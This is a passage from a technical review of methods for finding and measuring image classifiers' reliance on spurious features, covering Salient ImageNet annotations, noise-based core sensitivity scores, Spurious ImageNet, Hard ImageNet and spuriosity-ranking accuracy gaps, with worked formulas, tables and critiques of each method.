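The two accounts of this study differ on how many of the five workers had to agree. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* requires a majority and Wang and colleagues require at least four, but both report the same 4,763 pairs.

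Spurious features fail much more often than the overall rate, making up 12.6% of the pairs but 35% of the failures. A failed spurious feature may highlight water in its top images and something else in lower-ranked ones. A noise test using its mask would then corrupt the wrong region, and the resulting core accuracy (accuracy with only the surroundings corrupted) would partly measure something else. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi gave this as one reason for building their later masks from core features alone and treating everything outside them as surroundings.

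Ranking scores depend on sorting images by the activations of the spurious features themselves, so the same substitution isn't possible for them. If a feature responds to several unrelated things, the two ends of the ranking will differ less in the intended cue, and the accuracy gap between them will probably understate the model's reliance on it. Wang and colleagues measured gaps on all 357 classes, including any whose only spurious features had failed validation.

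The workers in the validation study also didn't check the original labels. They judged whether a feature kept highlighting the same attribute, which a mislabelled feature can do perfectly.

### A new head on fixed robust features

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute and data, so Wang and colleagues reuse the robust ImageNet network on other datasets. They freeze every layer except the head and train a new head on the new task, which takes minutes. They then compute importance and inspect features as before.

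On Waterbirds, this revealed features that focused entirely on the background, as well as core features such as long, curved necks for waterbirds and brightly colored feathers for landbirds. On a CelebA task of classifying hair as blond or brown, it revealed features that focused on faces. The images that activated these features most appeared to show people of one race, and the images that activated them least appeared to show people of another. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model may associate brown skin with brown hair, and would then be likely to misclassify blond people with brown skin. The usual benchmark for this dataset tests only gender as a spurious attribute, so a list of cues written in advance would have missed this one. But the evidence is a visual impression of the most and least activating images, and the claim about blond people with brown skin still needs to be tested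 by measuring accuracy on that group.

They also tried UTKFace, a set of face photographs not designed to contain a spurious correlation. Among the 15 most important features for each class, they found a suit and tie for "male", the color pink for "female" and glasses for "Indian".

These results are for a new head on top of a fixed network. A model trained from scratch on the same data can learn other features, so the method suggests cues to test in that model but can't establish that the model uses them. The new heads also varied in accuracy, with 95.3% on hair color in CelebA and 66.7% on race in UTKFace.

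### Looking for variation instead of averages

*Spurious Features Everywhere*, by Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, addresses the feeding-bowl problem. For each class, they compute every feature's contribution to the logit, $w_{ij}\,r_j(x)$, on every training image. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features along which the images vary most. In the otter example, the contributions have variances of 0.09 for the face, 0.46 for the water and 1.96 for the bowl, so the bowl would dominate the first component even though it has the lowest importance.

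The components still add up to the logit. Let $\psi_i(x)$ be the vector of contributions for class $i$, $\bar\psi_i$ its mean over the class, and $v_l$ the $l$-th component. Then

$$z_i(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}, \qquad \alpha_l(x) = \langle \mathbf{1}, v_l\rangle\,\langle \psi_i(x) - \bar\psi_i,\, v_l\rangle$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, so $\alpha_l(x)$ is the amount that component $l$ adds to the logit.

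Neuhaus and colleagues tested what a component responds to by changing a plain grey image to increase $\alpha_l$. If the resulting image looks like a bird feeder and a robust network confidently predicts "hummingbird", the feeder alone is probably enough to trigger the prediction. They did this for the 128 components with the most variance and kept the ten per class whose images got the highest confidence. One researcher labelled all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. A second person then checked the results, which left 322 spurious components in 233 classes.

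One of them was the bird feeder, which is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images but was missing from Singla and Feizi's top five features for the class. Neuhaus and colleagues repeated their analysis on Singla and Feizi's own robust network, so the difference doesn't come from using another surrogate. The five most important single features for hummingbirds all picked out similar images, while the top five components picked out different ones.

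Singla, Moayeri and Feizi labelled 630 features as spurious and Neuhaus and colleagues labelled 322, but the counts aren't comparable because Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for cues that could make the classifier predict a class when the object is absent.

To check the cues on real photographs, they built Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 images for each of 100 cues. Each image shows the cue but not the object, such as a feeder without a hummingbird. A model's score is the probability that it gives a real hummingbird a higher "hummingbird" probability than it gives a bare feeder, averaged over the 100 classes. A score of 1 is perfect. They also tested SpuFix, a correction that subtracts the positive contributions of the spurious components from the logit:

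| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Score | Score with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 (used to find the cues) | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |

More accurate models tended to score higher, and pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with more classes, helped. But the ResNet-101 scores 0.103 lower than the ResNet-50 despite being more accurate, so accuracy on familiar images doesn't reliably predict how easily a cue alone will fool a model.

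The SpuFix results are evidence that the model used the spurious components, because removing them changed its outputs. For each of the other models, Neuhaus and colleagues found the direction in the model's features that best matched each component and removed that direction's positive contribution. The gains were smaller for these models, perhaps because the matched directions captured only part of each cue.

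The scores don't estimate how often spurious cues cause mistakes in everyday use, because Neuhaus and colleagues accepted an image only if at least two of four chosen classifiers had made the mistake on it. The benchmark and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds also measure different failures. A model can label every bare feeder a hummingbird and still recognize hummingbirds away from feeders.

### Sparse autoencoders and vision-language models

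A single neural feature often responds to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that some features count as core or spurious for several classes whose images look quite different. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes the usual explanation, that networks represent more attributes than they have units by giving each attribute a direction across many units.

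A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Its encoder $e$ turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer vector with few nonzero entries, and its decoder $d$ reconstructs $h$ from it. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - d(e(h))\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert e(h)\rVert_1\big]$$

so that the reconstruction is accurate and, depending on $\lambda$, uses few entries. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this to vision transformers, training on the activations of individual image patches.

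Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Visual Mind*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for spurious cues in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They named each autoencoder entry after the nearest word or phrase among CLIP's text representations, so they needed no annotators. In one Waterbirds example, the model misclassified a waterbird on land as a landbird with 54% confidence, and the active entries included "tree" at 2.53 and "rock" at 2.46. Setting both to zero changed the prediction to "waterbird" with 89% confidence, while raising both to 5 gave "landbird" with 94%.

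The edit changes the representation of the model under study, so it directly tests whether that model uses the feature, without a surrogate. However, the result covers only one image, and the automatically generated feature names can be wrong.

Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler use of vision-language models. The user lists possible cues, ranks each class's images by their similarity to the text of each cue, and discards any cue for which the classifier being tested is equally accurate at both ends of the ranking. Testing another cue takes almost no effort, but the method can only test cues that someone has thought of.

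Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) needs no such list. It computes a heatmap for each of the classifier's decisions and groups similar heatmaps, in the hope that each group reflects one way of reaching a decision. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy on small datasets with very strong spurious correlations and found that it struggled with complex features and severe imbalance between groups. Conflicting examples are also hardest to collect by hand under these conditions.

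### Cues the procedure misses

Annotators may not recognize a cue that has no particular location, such as a color cast over the whole photograph. The CelebA result shows that they sometimes identify an attribute such as skin color when it coincides with a region, but only if someone notices the pattern across images.

Inspecting five features per class also leaves many unexamined. In the first study, workers found at least 19 spurious features at each rank, with more at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three, so there are probably others below rank five. The 643 ImageNet classes without a labelled spurious feature may still have some. Of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, 46 had none in Singla and Feizi's labels, although Neuhaus and colleagues chose those 100 from their own findings, so the comparison favors their method.

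The judged model may also use cues that the surrogate doesn't. Wang and colleagues argue that this rarely matters, because the data determine which patterns predict a class and nearly all models will learn the strongest ones. They note that very different models have large accuracy gaps on largely the same classes. However, they computed those gaps from cues found using the surrogate, so the agreement can't reveal cues that only the other models use. They expect such cues to be mostly patterns with no meaning to people. A faint watermark or a scanner's noise pattern could be an exception, since adversarial training discourages reliance on anything a small pixel change can erase, while a standard model can still use it.

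## Adding noise to core and spurious regions

A mask shows where a cue is in an image, so researchers can add noise to that region and measure how a model's accuracy changes. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* assumes that noise in a region should not affect a model that doesn't use the region's content, so a drop in accuracy means the model was using it.

The premise works in only one direction. If accuracy stays the same, the model may still use the region, because the noise may be too weak to hide the cue. A reliance score also assumes that a larger drop in accuracy means heavier reliance, which the premise doesn't establish.

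### The drake and the first version of the test

Singla and Feizi took an image $x$, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and a feature's soft mask $m$, and computed

$$x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $z$ is standard normal noise, drawn separately for every pixel value, and $\odot$ multiplies the noise and the mask pixel by pixel. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ where the mask is 1, and pixels stay unchanged where it is 0. They chose $\sigma = 0.25$, about 64 of 256 brightness levels, because the image's content remains visible at that level.

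Adding noise to a region makes the results easier to interpret than painting it black. Standard ImageNet models haven't trained on images with black holes in them, so it would be hard to tell whether a drop in accuracy came from the missing cue or the unfamiliar hole. Noise also does less harm when a mask is inaccurate, and it occurs in images from real cameras.

The most striking example is the class "drake". A standard ResNet-50 recognized 95.4% of the drakes in the original images. Adding noise to any one spurious feature, such as water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points (27 of the feature's 65 images), while adding noise to any one core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points (three of 65).

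In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, adding noise to a spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than adding noise to some core feature. This criterion is lenient because it can compare the spurious feature with the largest drop in a class to the core feature with the smallest.

Singla and Feizi then pooled the features and compared four standard models. At every noise level, noise in the spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much as noise in the core regions, and they concluded that the models don't distinguish between the two. The effect varied a lot between classes. The ResNet-50 classified every clean image of a triumphal arch and of an ostrich correctly, but with very strong noise ($\sigma = 2$) in the spurious regions, it recognized about 40% of the arches and almost none of the ostriches.

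### Three faults and a revised test

The pooled comparison had three faults, which Singla, Moayeri and Feizi set out to correct:

- The two accuracies came from different images. Only images with a spurious mask counted toward one, and only images with a core mask counted toward the other. With all 1,000 classes annotated, the first would cover 357 classes and the second 985.
- Spurious masks are less reliable than core masks, as the annotators' validation study had found.
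- The masks overlapped. A mask for a background feature could also cover much of the animal, so noise meant for the background damaged both.

The revised test needs only core masks. For each image, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi combine the masks of its core features by taking the highest value at each pixel. Because these masks often miss part of the object, they then widen the combined mask with 15 passes of dilation, which replaces each pixel's value with the highest value in the 5-by-5 square around it. Each pass extends the mask by two pixels in every direction, so the final mask $\tilde c$ reaches 30 pixels further, about an eighth of the width of a 224-pixel image. Everything outside it counts as spurious.

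Core accuracy is accuracy on $x + \sigma\,(z \odot (1-\tilde c))$, which has noise outside the core region. Spurious accuracy is accuracy on $x + \sigma\,(z \odot \tilde c)$, which has noise inside it. Each is named for the part of the image left intact. Both are averages over classes, computed on the same images with $\sigma = 0.25$. A model that relies on core features should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

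### Relative core sensitivity

Using the difference between the two accuracies alone would penalize models that tolerate noise well. If a model keeps 95% accuracy wherever the noise falls, the difference will be close to zero regardless of which region the model relies on. Relative core sensitivity (RCS) therefore divides the difference by the largest one possible for a model with the same average accuracy under noise.

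Let $C$ be core accuracy, $S$ spurious accuracy, $a = (C+S)/2$ their average and $g = C - S$ the gap. Then

$$C = a + \tfrac{g}{2}, \qquad S = a - \tfrac{g}{2}$$

Since $C$ can't exceed 1, $g$ is at most $2(1-a)$. Since $S$ can't fall below 0, $g$ is at most $2a$. The smaller of these limits applies, which gives

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{C - S}{2\min(a,\,1-a)}$$

RCS ranges from −1 to 1, and it is 0 when noise does equal damage in both regions.

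Singla, Moayeri and Feizi trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way and another with two measures against spurious reliance. For a random half of the training batches, they added noise outside the core masks. They also penalized the model when small changes to pixels outside the masks would have affected its loss. The published accuracies give:

| Training | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | Average | Gap | Largest possible gap | RCS |
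|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.02% | 12.12% | 32.07% | 39.90 | 64.14 | 0.622 |
| Against spurious reliance | 63.86% | 8.97% | 36.42% | 54.89 | 72.83 | 0.754 |

The published RCS values, 0.624 and 0.759, are slightly higher. They are averages over four training runs, and an average of ratios usually differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose two runs both have 64% core accuracy, but one has 6% spurious accuracy and the other has 12%. Their RCS values are 0.829 and 0.684, which average 0.756. Averaging the spurious accuracies first gives 9%, which yields an RCS of 0.753.

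The improvement is large, and accuracy on clean images didn't fall (74.37% before, 74.95% after). But the second model was trained on the kind of noise that the test uses, in the same part of the image. It may have learned to tolerate noise around the object without learning to ignore the surroundings. The penalty alone, which involves no noise, raised RCS only from 0.624 to 0.633, well within the spread between runs, while noise alone raised it to 0.692.

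### The survey of 42 models

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi then computed RCS for 42 pretrained models, without changing any of their weights. The average was 0.41 for convolutional networks, such as ResNets, and 0.23 for vision transformers. The two lowest values belonged to transformers from CLIP used "zero-shot", meaning that they classified images by comparing them with captions and had no head trained on ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. Some of the results were:

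| Model | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.22% | 84.47% | 57.59% | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (limit 3) | 81.98% | 76.90% | 56.26% | 0.31 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.18% | 91.16% | 82.32% | 0.33 |
| Inception-V4 | 87.55% | 81.93% | 67.70% | 0.28 |
| DeiT-S/16 (transformer) | 93.06% | 91.44% | 87.06% | 0.20 |
| ViT-T/16 (small transformer) | 61.06% | 36.81% | 11.73% | 0.52 |
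| CLIP ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 73.08% | 65.41% | 55.83% | 0.12 |

EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 differ by only 0.37 points in clean accuracy, but EfficientNet-B4's core accuracy is 9.23 points higher. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi rightly take this as evidence that clean accuracy doesn't fully describe a model, but the gap is mainly due to EfficientNet-B4's greater tolerance of noise rather than a difference in reliance on spurious features. EfficientNet-B4 is also 14.62 points more accurate when the noise falls on the object, and the two models' RCS values are only 0.05 apart.

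EfficientNet-B4 was also one of four models whose accuracy rose when noise covered the surroundings, in its case by 3.98 points. The surroundings therefore affected its predictions, but on balance they lowered its accuracy on these images.

A larger problem is that RCS corrects for how well a model tolerates noise but not for the mistakes it makes without any. When $a$ is above one half, as it is for nearly all the pretrained models, we can rewrite RCS using the error rates $E_C = 1 - C$ and $E_S = 1 - S$:

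$$\text{RCS} = \frac{E_S - E_C}{E_S + E_C}$$

Images that the model gets wrong both with and without noise count toward both error rates. They cancel in the numerator but add up in the denominator, so they pull RCS toward zero.

This affects the finding about adversarial training. Noise on the object lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 34.6 points and noise around it by 7.8 points, a ratio of about 4.5. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the losses were 25.7 and 5.1 points, a ratio of about 5.1. By this measure, the adversarially trained model depends slightly more on the object, yet its RCS is much lower because it misclassifies 18% of the clean images. For ResNet-18, adversarial training lowers the ratio from 5.5 to 4.1, so the evidence is mixed. The drop in the average RCS comes entirely from the models trained against larger pixel changes (limit 3). The two models trained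 with a limit of 1 average 0.45, about the same as the standard models.

The low values for CLIP have a similar weakness. The test images come from ImageNet's training set, so most of the other models had trained on them with labels, but CLIP had not. CLIP's transformers misclassified 23% to 27% of the clean images. However, noise on the object reduced CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy only 2.2 times as much as noise around it, compared with 3.7 times for DeiT-S, so mistakes on clean images explain only part of CLIP's low score. The difference between DeiT-S and the ResNet-50 is also smaller when measured by this ratio, but it doesn't disappear.

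ViT-T/16 has the highest RCS of any transformer in the survey and the lowest ratio of losses of all 42 models, at 2.0, but neither number is trustworthy. The model's clean accuracy is only 61%, so noise on the object, which lowered it by 49 points, couldn't have lowered it much further. Its average accuracy under noise, $a$, is also below one half, so $2a$ becomes the limit in the denominator of RCS. RCS is safest for comparing models with similar clean accuracy and noise tolerance.

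### Hand-drawn outlines on RIVAL10 and Hard ImageNet

RCS is a renamed version of relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), which Moayeri, Pope and colleagues had introduced shortly before in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022). RFS uses the same formula, but its regions are the object and the background, and people drew the outlines by hand. The study's dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes such as "dog", "ship" and "truck". Moayeri, Pope and colleagues froze each model, trained a new head for the ten classes, and tested the model at seven noise levels from 30/255 to 210/255. All the models had over 90% accuracy on clean images.

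Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, much lower than standard ResNets. Mistakes on clean images are a less likely explanation here, because these models had between 92% and 97% clean accuracy. Unlike in the larger survey, the limit used in adversarial training made little difference. The two studies' results on adversarial training agree, but RIVAL10 provides the better evidence.

At low noise levels, transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets, but their RFS rose as the noise increased, while that of ResNets stayed about the same. The larger survey used only $\sigma = 0.25$, close to the second-lowest of the seven levels used on RIVAL10, so its ranking of transformers below convolutional networks might not hold under stronger noise.

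*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) studies the 15 ImageNet classes for which annotators had marked all five features as spurious, including "ski", "snorkel", "hockey puck" and "howler monkey". The RCS survey left these classes out because they have no core masks, so workers outlined the objects by hand. The models' RFS was often negative, meaning that noise in the background reduced accuracy more than noise on the object. With new heads for the 15 classes and $\sigma = 0.25$, RFS was −0.18 for a ResNet-50 and −0.19 for DeiT-S.

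They also removed the object altogether, either by painting it grey, by painting its whole bounding box grey, or by covering the box with a neighboring piece of the image:

| Model with new head | Intact image | Grey object | Grey box | Neighboring tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 96.79% | 84.22% | 80.48% | 81.15% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.25% | 75.94% | 69.39% | 67.38% |

The models could usually name an object's class even after the object was removed, while guessing among the 15 classes would be right 6.7% of the time. This shows that the background is enough for the prediction. But with the object gone, a model has little else to go on, so the result can't show how much weight the background has when the object is visible.

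Objects in these classes tend to be small and off-center, and the standard cropping of test images sometimes removes them completely. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that ImageNet as a whole is biased toward large, centered objects, so these classes are unusual. Size also affects the noise test, because equal noise per pixel adds up to more noise in a larger region. When Moayeri, Pope and colleagues gave both regions the same total noise, the trends barely changed on RIVAL10, but equalizing the noise mattered more on Hard ImageNet. At low levels of equalized noise, models with new heads had about the same RFS on Hard ImageNet as on RIVAL10.

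### Why accuracy can fall in a model that ignores the region

Singla and Feizi rejected black patches because they are unfamiliar to models, but most of the models they tested hadn't trained on photographs with noise in only one region either. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that an unfamiliar edit can badly distort a model's predictions. When they blacked out small patches of ImageNet images, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". In their example, the model classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, presumably because of the pattern of black squares.

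The ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first. The noise test assumes that this doesn't happen. ResNets trained with half of the patches missing changed their predictions much less often, so much of the effect must have come from the model's unfamiliarity with missing patches. Filling the patches in other ways led to similar conclusions. Noise at $\sigma = 0.25$ leaves the image visible and is probably milder, but it may still change predictions because it is unfamiliar.

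The effect can also differ between architectures. In a ResNet-50, each neural feature is an average of activations over a 7-by-7 grid. In an invented example, a feature for the otter's face has an activation of 12 at six positions and 0 at the other 43, for an average of 1.47. If noise in the background raises those 43 activations to 0.5, the average becomes 1.91. Noise could also raise a feature that counts toward another class, which might change the prediction even if the head gives no weight to any background feature.

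Transformers combine information from different image regions differently than ResNets do, and Moayeri and colleagues found signs that damage to one region spreads less in transformers. When they painted the backgrounds grey and trained new heads on the resulting images, only the heads using transformer features were still highly accurate. A difference in RCS between a ResNet and a transformer may therefore partly reflect how each handles local damage.

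The masks also separate the core and spurious regions imperfectly. Because they are soft, a pixel with a mask value of 0.6 receives noise with standard deviation 0.10 in one test and 0.15 in the other, so both tests damage it. Dilation adds a band of surroundings to the core region, so water touching the otter's fur counts as core, and a model that relies on that water will seem less dependent on spurious features than it is. Hand-drawn outlines avoid this problem but can leave the object's shape visible. On Hard ImageNet, replacing the grey silhouette with a grey box lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by a further 6.5 points, so the model was probably using the silhouette to help identify the object.

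### Other ways to remove a region

Every alternative to noise has a drawback, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that researchers haven't agreed on the best way to erase information from an image. Blurring hides detail but keeps color, so a blurred lawn is still green. Inpainting fills the region with plausible new content, so the image looks more natural. But the most plausible surroundings for an otter include water, so the inpainting model may put that cue back.

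Vision transformers allow a cleaner kind of removal because nothing has to fill the gap. They convert each patch of the image into a vector called a token and can process an image with some tokens missing. Jain and colleagues found that when tokens were missing, a transformer mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related class.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a reliance score. The method removes each of an image's 196 tokens, one at a time, and records how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls. It then divides the average fall for tokens outside the object's bounding box by the average for tokens inside. A value above 1 means that removing a token outside the box lowers confidence more, on average, than removing one inside. A second version compares only the most influential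 token outside the box with the most influential one inside, which helps with small cues such as watermarks.

The method doesn't work on convolutional networks, which need a complete image. It can also underestimate reliance on large cues. If water fills 80 patches, removing one leaves 79, and the model's confidence may hardly change even if the model relies heavily on water. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their score leaves out interactions between tokens.

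Different ways of removing a region can lead to opposite conclusions about the same change to a model. On Hard ImageNet, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi retrained the ResNet-50's head on images chosen to balance strong and weak spurious cues. Accuracy with the object's box painted grey fell from 69.39% to 67.51%, which suggests slightly less reliance on the background. But RFS at $\sigma = 0.25$ fell from −0.18 to −0.27, which suggests more reliance on it.

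Swapping the background is a harder test than erasing it, because the new background can point to a wrong class. In the earlier two-feature example, the head with weights $(1, 0.85)$ correctly classified 99.8% of aligned examples and 59.0% of conflicting ones. If noise erased the cue, so that the spurious feature averaged zero, accuracy would be $\Phi(2/1.312) = 93.6\%$. Kirichenko and colleagues' standard Waterbirds model likewise did far better on grey backgrounds than on its worst group. A model can therefore lose only a modest amount of accuracy in a noise test and still fail badly when the cue is reversed.

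## Ranking images by spuriosity and measuring the accuracy gap

Photographs within a class already differ in how strongly they show spurious cues. Otter photographs, for example, show different amounts of water. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues sort the images in each class by the strength of these cues, which they call spuriosity, and compare a model's accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. This leaves the images unaltered, whereas adding noise, grey boxes or swapped backgrounds produces images unlike the ones the model trained on.

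### Scoring the images

Let $\mathcal{S}_i$ be the set of surrogate features that annotators labelled as spurious for class $i$. The spuriosity of an image $x$ from that class is

$$s_i(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{S}_i}\frac{r_j(x)-\mu_{ij}}{\sigma_{ij}}$$

where $\mu_{ij}$ and $\sigma_{ij}$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $j$ over the images of class $i$. Without this standardization, a feature with large activations would dominate the average.

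Take the five invented otter pictures from the importance example, and suppose that annotators marked both water and the feeding bowl as spurious. Water has a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 1.36, and the bowl has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2:

| Image | Water | Bowl | Water, standardized | Bowl, standardized | Spuriosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.44 | −0.50 | −0.03 |
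| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1.18 | −0.50 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.44 | −0.50 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.77 | −0.50 | −1.13 |
| 5 (zoo) | 2 | 5 | −0.29 | 2.00 | 0.85 |

The order from highest to lowest is image 5, image 2, images 1 and 3 (tied), and image 4. The zoo otter comes first even though its picture has less water than average. The formula doesn't include the head's weights, so every spurious feature counts equally, however little it contributes to the logit.

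The order also depends on which features the annotators saw. If the bowl feature had not been in the top five, the ranking would depend only on the water feature, and the zoo otter would drop from first to fourth.

### How precisely ten images measure a gap

The spurious gap of model $m$ on class $i$ is its accuracy on the $k$ highest-ranked images minus its accuracy on the $k$ lowest-ranked ones:

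$$G_i(m) = A_i^{\text{high}}(m) - A_i^{\text{low}}(m)$$

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues use $k = 10$. A positive gap means the model is more accurate when the cues are present. The surrogate only chooses the images, so anyone who has the ranking can compute the gap from a model's outputs, without access to its weights.

Ten images are very few. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 80% on images of high spuriosity and 60% on images of low spuriosity. If we treat the ten images at each end as a random sample of such images, the standard error of the gap is

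$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{10} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10}} = \sqrt{0.016 + 0.024} = 0.20$$

The true gap and the standard error are both 20 points, so a 95% interval runs from about −20 to 60. The gap for one class and one model is almost useless as a measurement. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 160 images at each end, many of them less extreme examples.

Averaging the gap over 357 classes reduces its standard error to $0.20/\sqrt{357}$, or about 1 percentage point. Comparing two models on the same images also cancels some of the error that comes from the choice of images.

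### Differences between classes and between models

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy gaps for 89 models on the 357 ImageNet classes with at least one labelled spurious feature. Accuracy was 10% to 30% lower where these features were absent, and even the best models had a gap.

Models' gaps may differ partly because their overall accuracies differ. A model that scores 95% and 85% at the two ends of the ranking has a gap of 10 points, while one that scores 80% and 60% has a gap of 20. On the probit scale, both drop by about 0.6. Comparing raw gaps would make the weaker model look twice as reliant on the cues, although both models could lie on the same trend line. The gap would be informative about effective robustness only if it distinguished between models of similar accuracy.

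The variance of the gaps was 3.1 times as large across classes as across models, so the standard deviation was about 1.8 times as large. The models also tended to have large gaps on the same classes. The correlation between two models' class-wise gaps averaged 0.69, a figure labeled $r$ in the main text and $r^2$ in an appendix. One model's gaps account for 48% of the variance in another's if 0.69 is $r$, and 69% if it is $r^2$.

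This suggests that the ranking is better for predicting which classes will fail than which model will. A forecaster could measure the gaps on a freely available model, list the 20 classes with the largest gaps, and expect trouble with the same classes in an untested model. The list would be little help in choosing which of two models to deploy.

Two things could make the class-level result look stronger than it is. First, all 89 models were tested on the same 20 images per class. If three of the ten low-ranked otter images are blurred, every model's gap on otters grows, which increases the variance across classes and the correlation between models even if no model relies on water. Computing one model's gaps on half of the images and the other model's on the other half would remove this effect. Second, hard classes have more room for a gap. A model that gets 99% of a class right can't have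 a large gap on it, so a forecast of failing classes has to outperform one based on each class's ordinary accuracy.

*Corner Cases* measures something similar by removing the main object from each image, filling the hole with plausible background and recording how often a ConvNeXt-Base still predicts the right class. The classes selected because accuracy stayed high include "snorkel", "volleyball" and "canoe". Snorkel is also one of the Hard ImageNet classes, for which annotators found only spurious features. This overlap is some independent evidence that models tend to rely on spurious features for certain classes. However, a model that can recognize a class from its background may still recognize the object against an unusual background.

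Comparisons between types of model are less certain, because the introduction and the results section of *Spuriosity Rankings* describe CLIP and adversarially trained models in opposite ways. The results section is the better guide because it reports the measurements. It shows that CLIP is comparatively robust to missing cues, although the noise tests had ranked it among the models most reliant on spurious features. *From What to How* (2025) supports the favorable view of CLIP. It tested whether models could tell true images of a class from images showing only a spurious cue, including 50 cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found. CLIP was more robust to these than linear classifiers, but much worse when a class name was ambiguous, such as "crane", or when an image contained misleading text.

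The choice of surrogate could also enlarge the accuracy gaps measured for adversarially trained models. The surrogate is itself adversarially trained, so its ranking may pick out the cues that similar models use and miss some that standard models use.

Retraining only the classifier's head on low-spuriosity images shrinks the gap, so the gap is unlikely to exist purely because some images are harder for any model.

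### Classes with negative gaps

The gap was negative in 56 of the 357 classes (15.7%), meaning that models did better when the spurious cues were weak. It was most negative for "car wheel", at −54.2 points. This figure must be an average over models, because a single model's gap is always a multiple of ten points when $k = 10$.

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues explain negative gaps by noting that a cue that is spurious for one class is often core for another. A high-spuriosity photograph of a car wheel probably shows much of the car. The car's body is core for classes such as "sports car", so a model may predict one of those and be marked wrong. Relying on the spurious cue for "car wheel" then lowers the model's accuracy on the images that contain the cue.

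The labels are sometimes at fault too. If a picture shows both a wheel and a sports car, either answer is reasonable, but only one counts as correct in ImageNet. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues therefore also checked their results against ReaL, a later relabelling of ImageNet's validation images that can give an image several correct classes. Label errors can also distort the gap in the other direction. A picture wrongly labelled "otter" probably shows no water, so it ranks low, and a model that correctly identifies the object is marked wrong.

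Chance could account for many of the smaller negative gaps. If every class had a true gap of 20 points and a standard error of 20 points, about 16% of classes would have a negative measured gap, almost exactly the share Moayeri, Wang and colleagues found. Averaging over 89 models reduces the error because they don't all miss the same images, but it can't remove the error that comes from which images happen to be in the test. The gap for car wheel is too far below zero for chance to be a plausible explanation.

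Averaging the gaps over classes lets positive and negative gaps cancel. Two classes with gaps of 30 and −30 points average zero, yet removing the cues would change accuracy on both. The cancellation matters if the new data contain more of one class than the other.

### Other differences between the two ends

The images at the two ends of a ranking may differ in more than the spurious cue. An otter in water is often half submerged, so less of its body is visible than on land. A photographer on a riverbank may also be further from the animal than one at a zoo. Either difference could change the accuracy of a model that does not rely on water at all.

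This problem has already come up with CounterAnimals, a benchmark that compares CLIP's accuracy on animals photographed against common and unusual backgrounds. CLIP is less accurate on the unusual backgrounds, which seemed to show that it relies on background. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used masks to isolate the animal before classification, and for some CLIP models the drop hardly changed. If the background had caused the drop, removing it should have closed most of the gap. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) instead traces CLIP's errors on the benchmark to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar classes.

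CounterAnimals sorts images by background rather than by neural features, so these results don't directly refute the gaps reported in *Spuriosity Rankings*. But the spuriosity formula has no term for the object's size or pose either. A useful test of any ranking would be to isolate the object in both sets of images and check how much of the gap remains.

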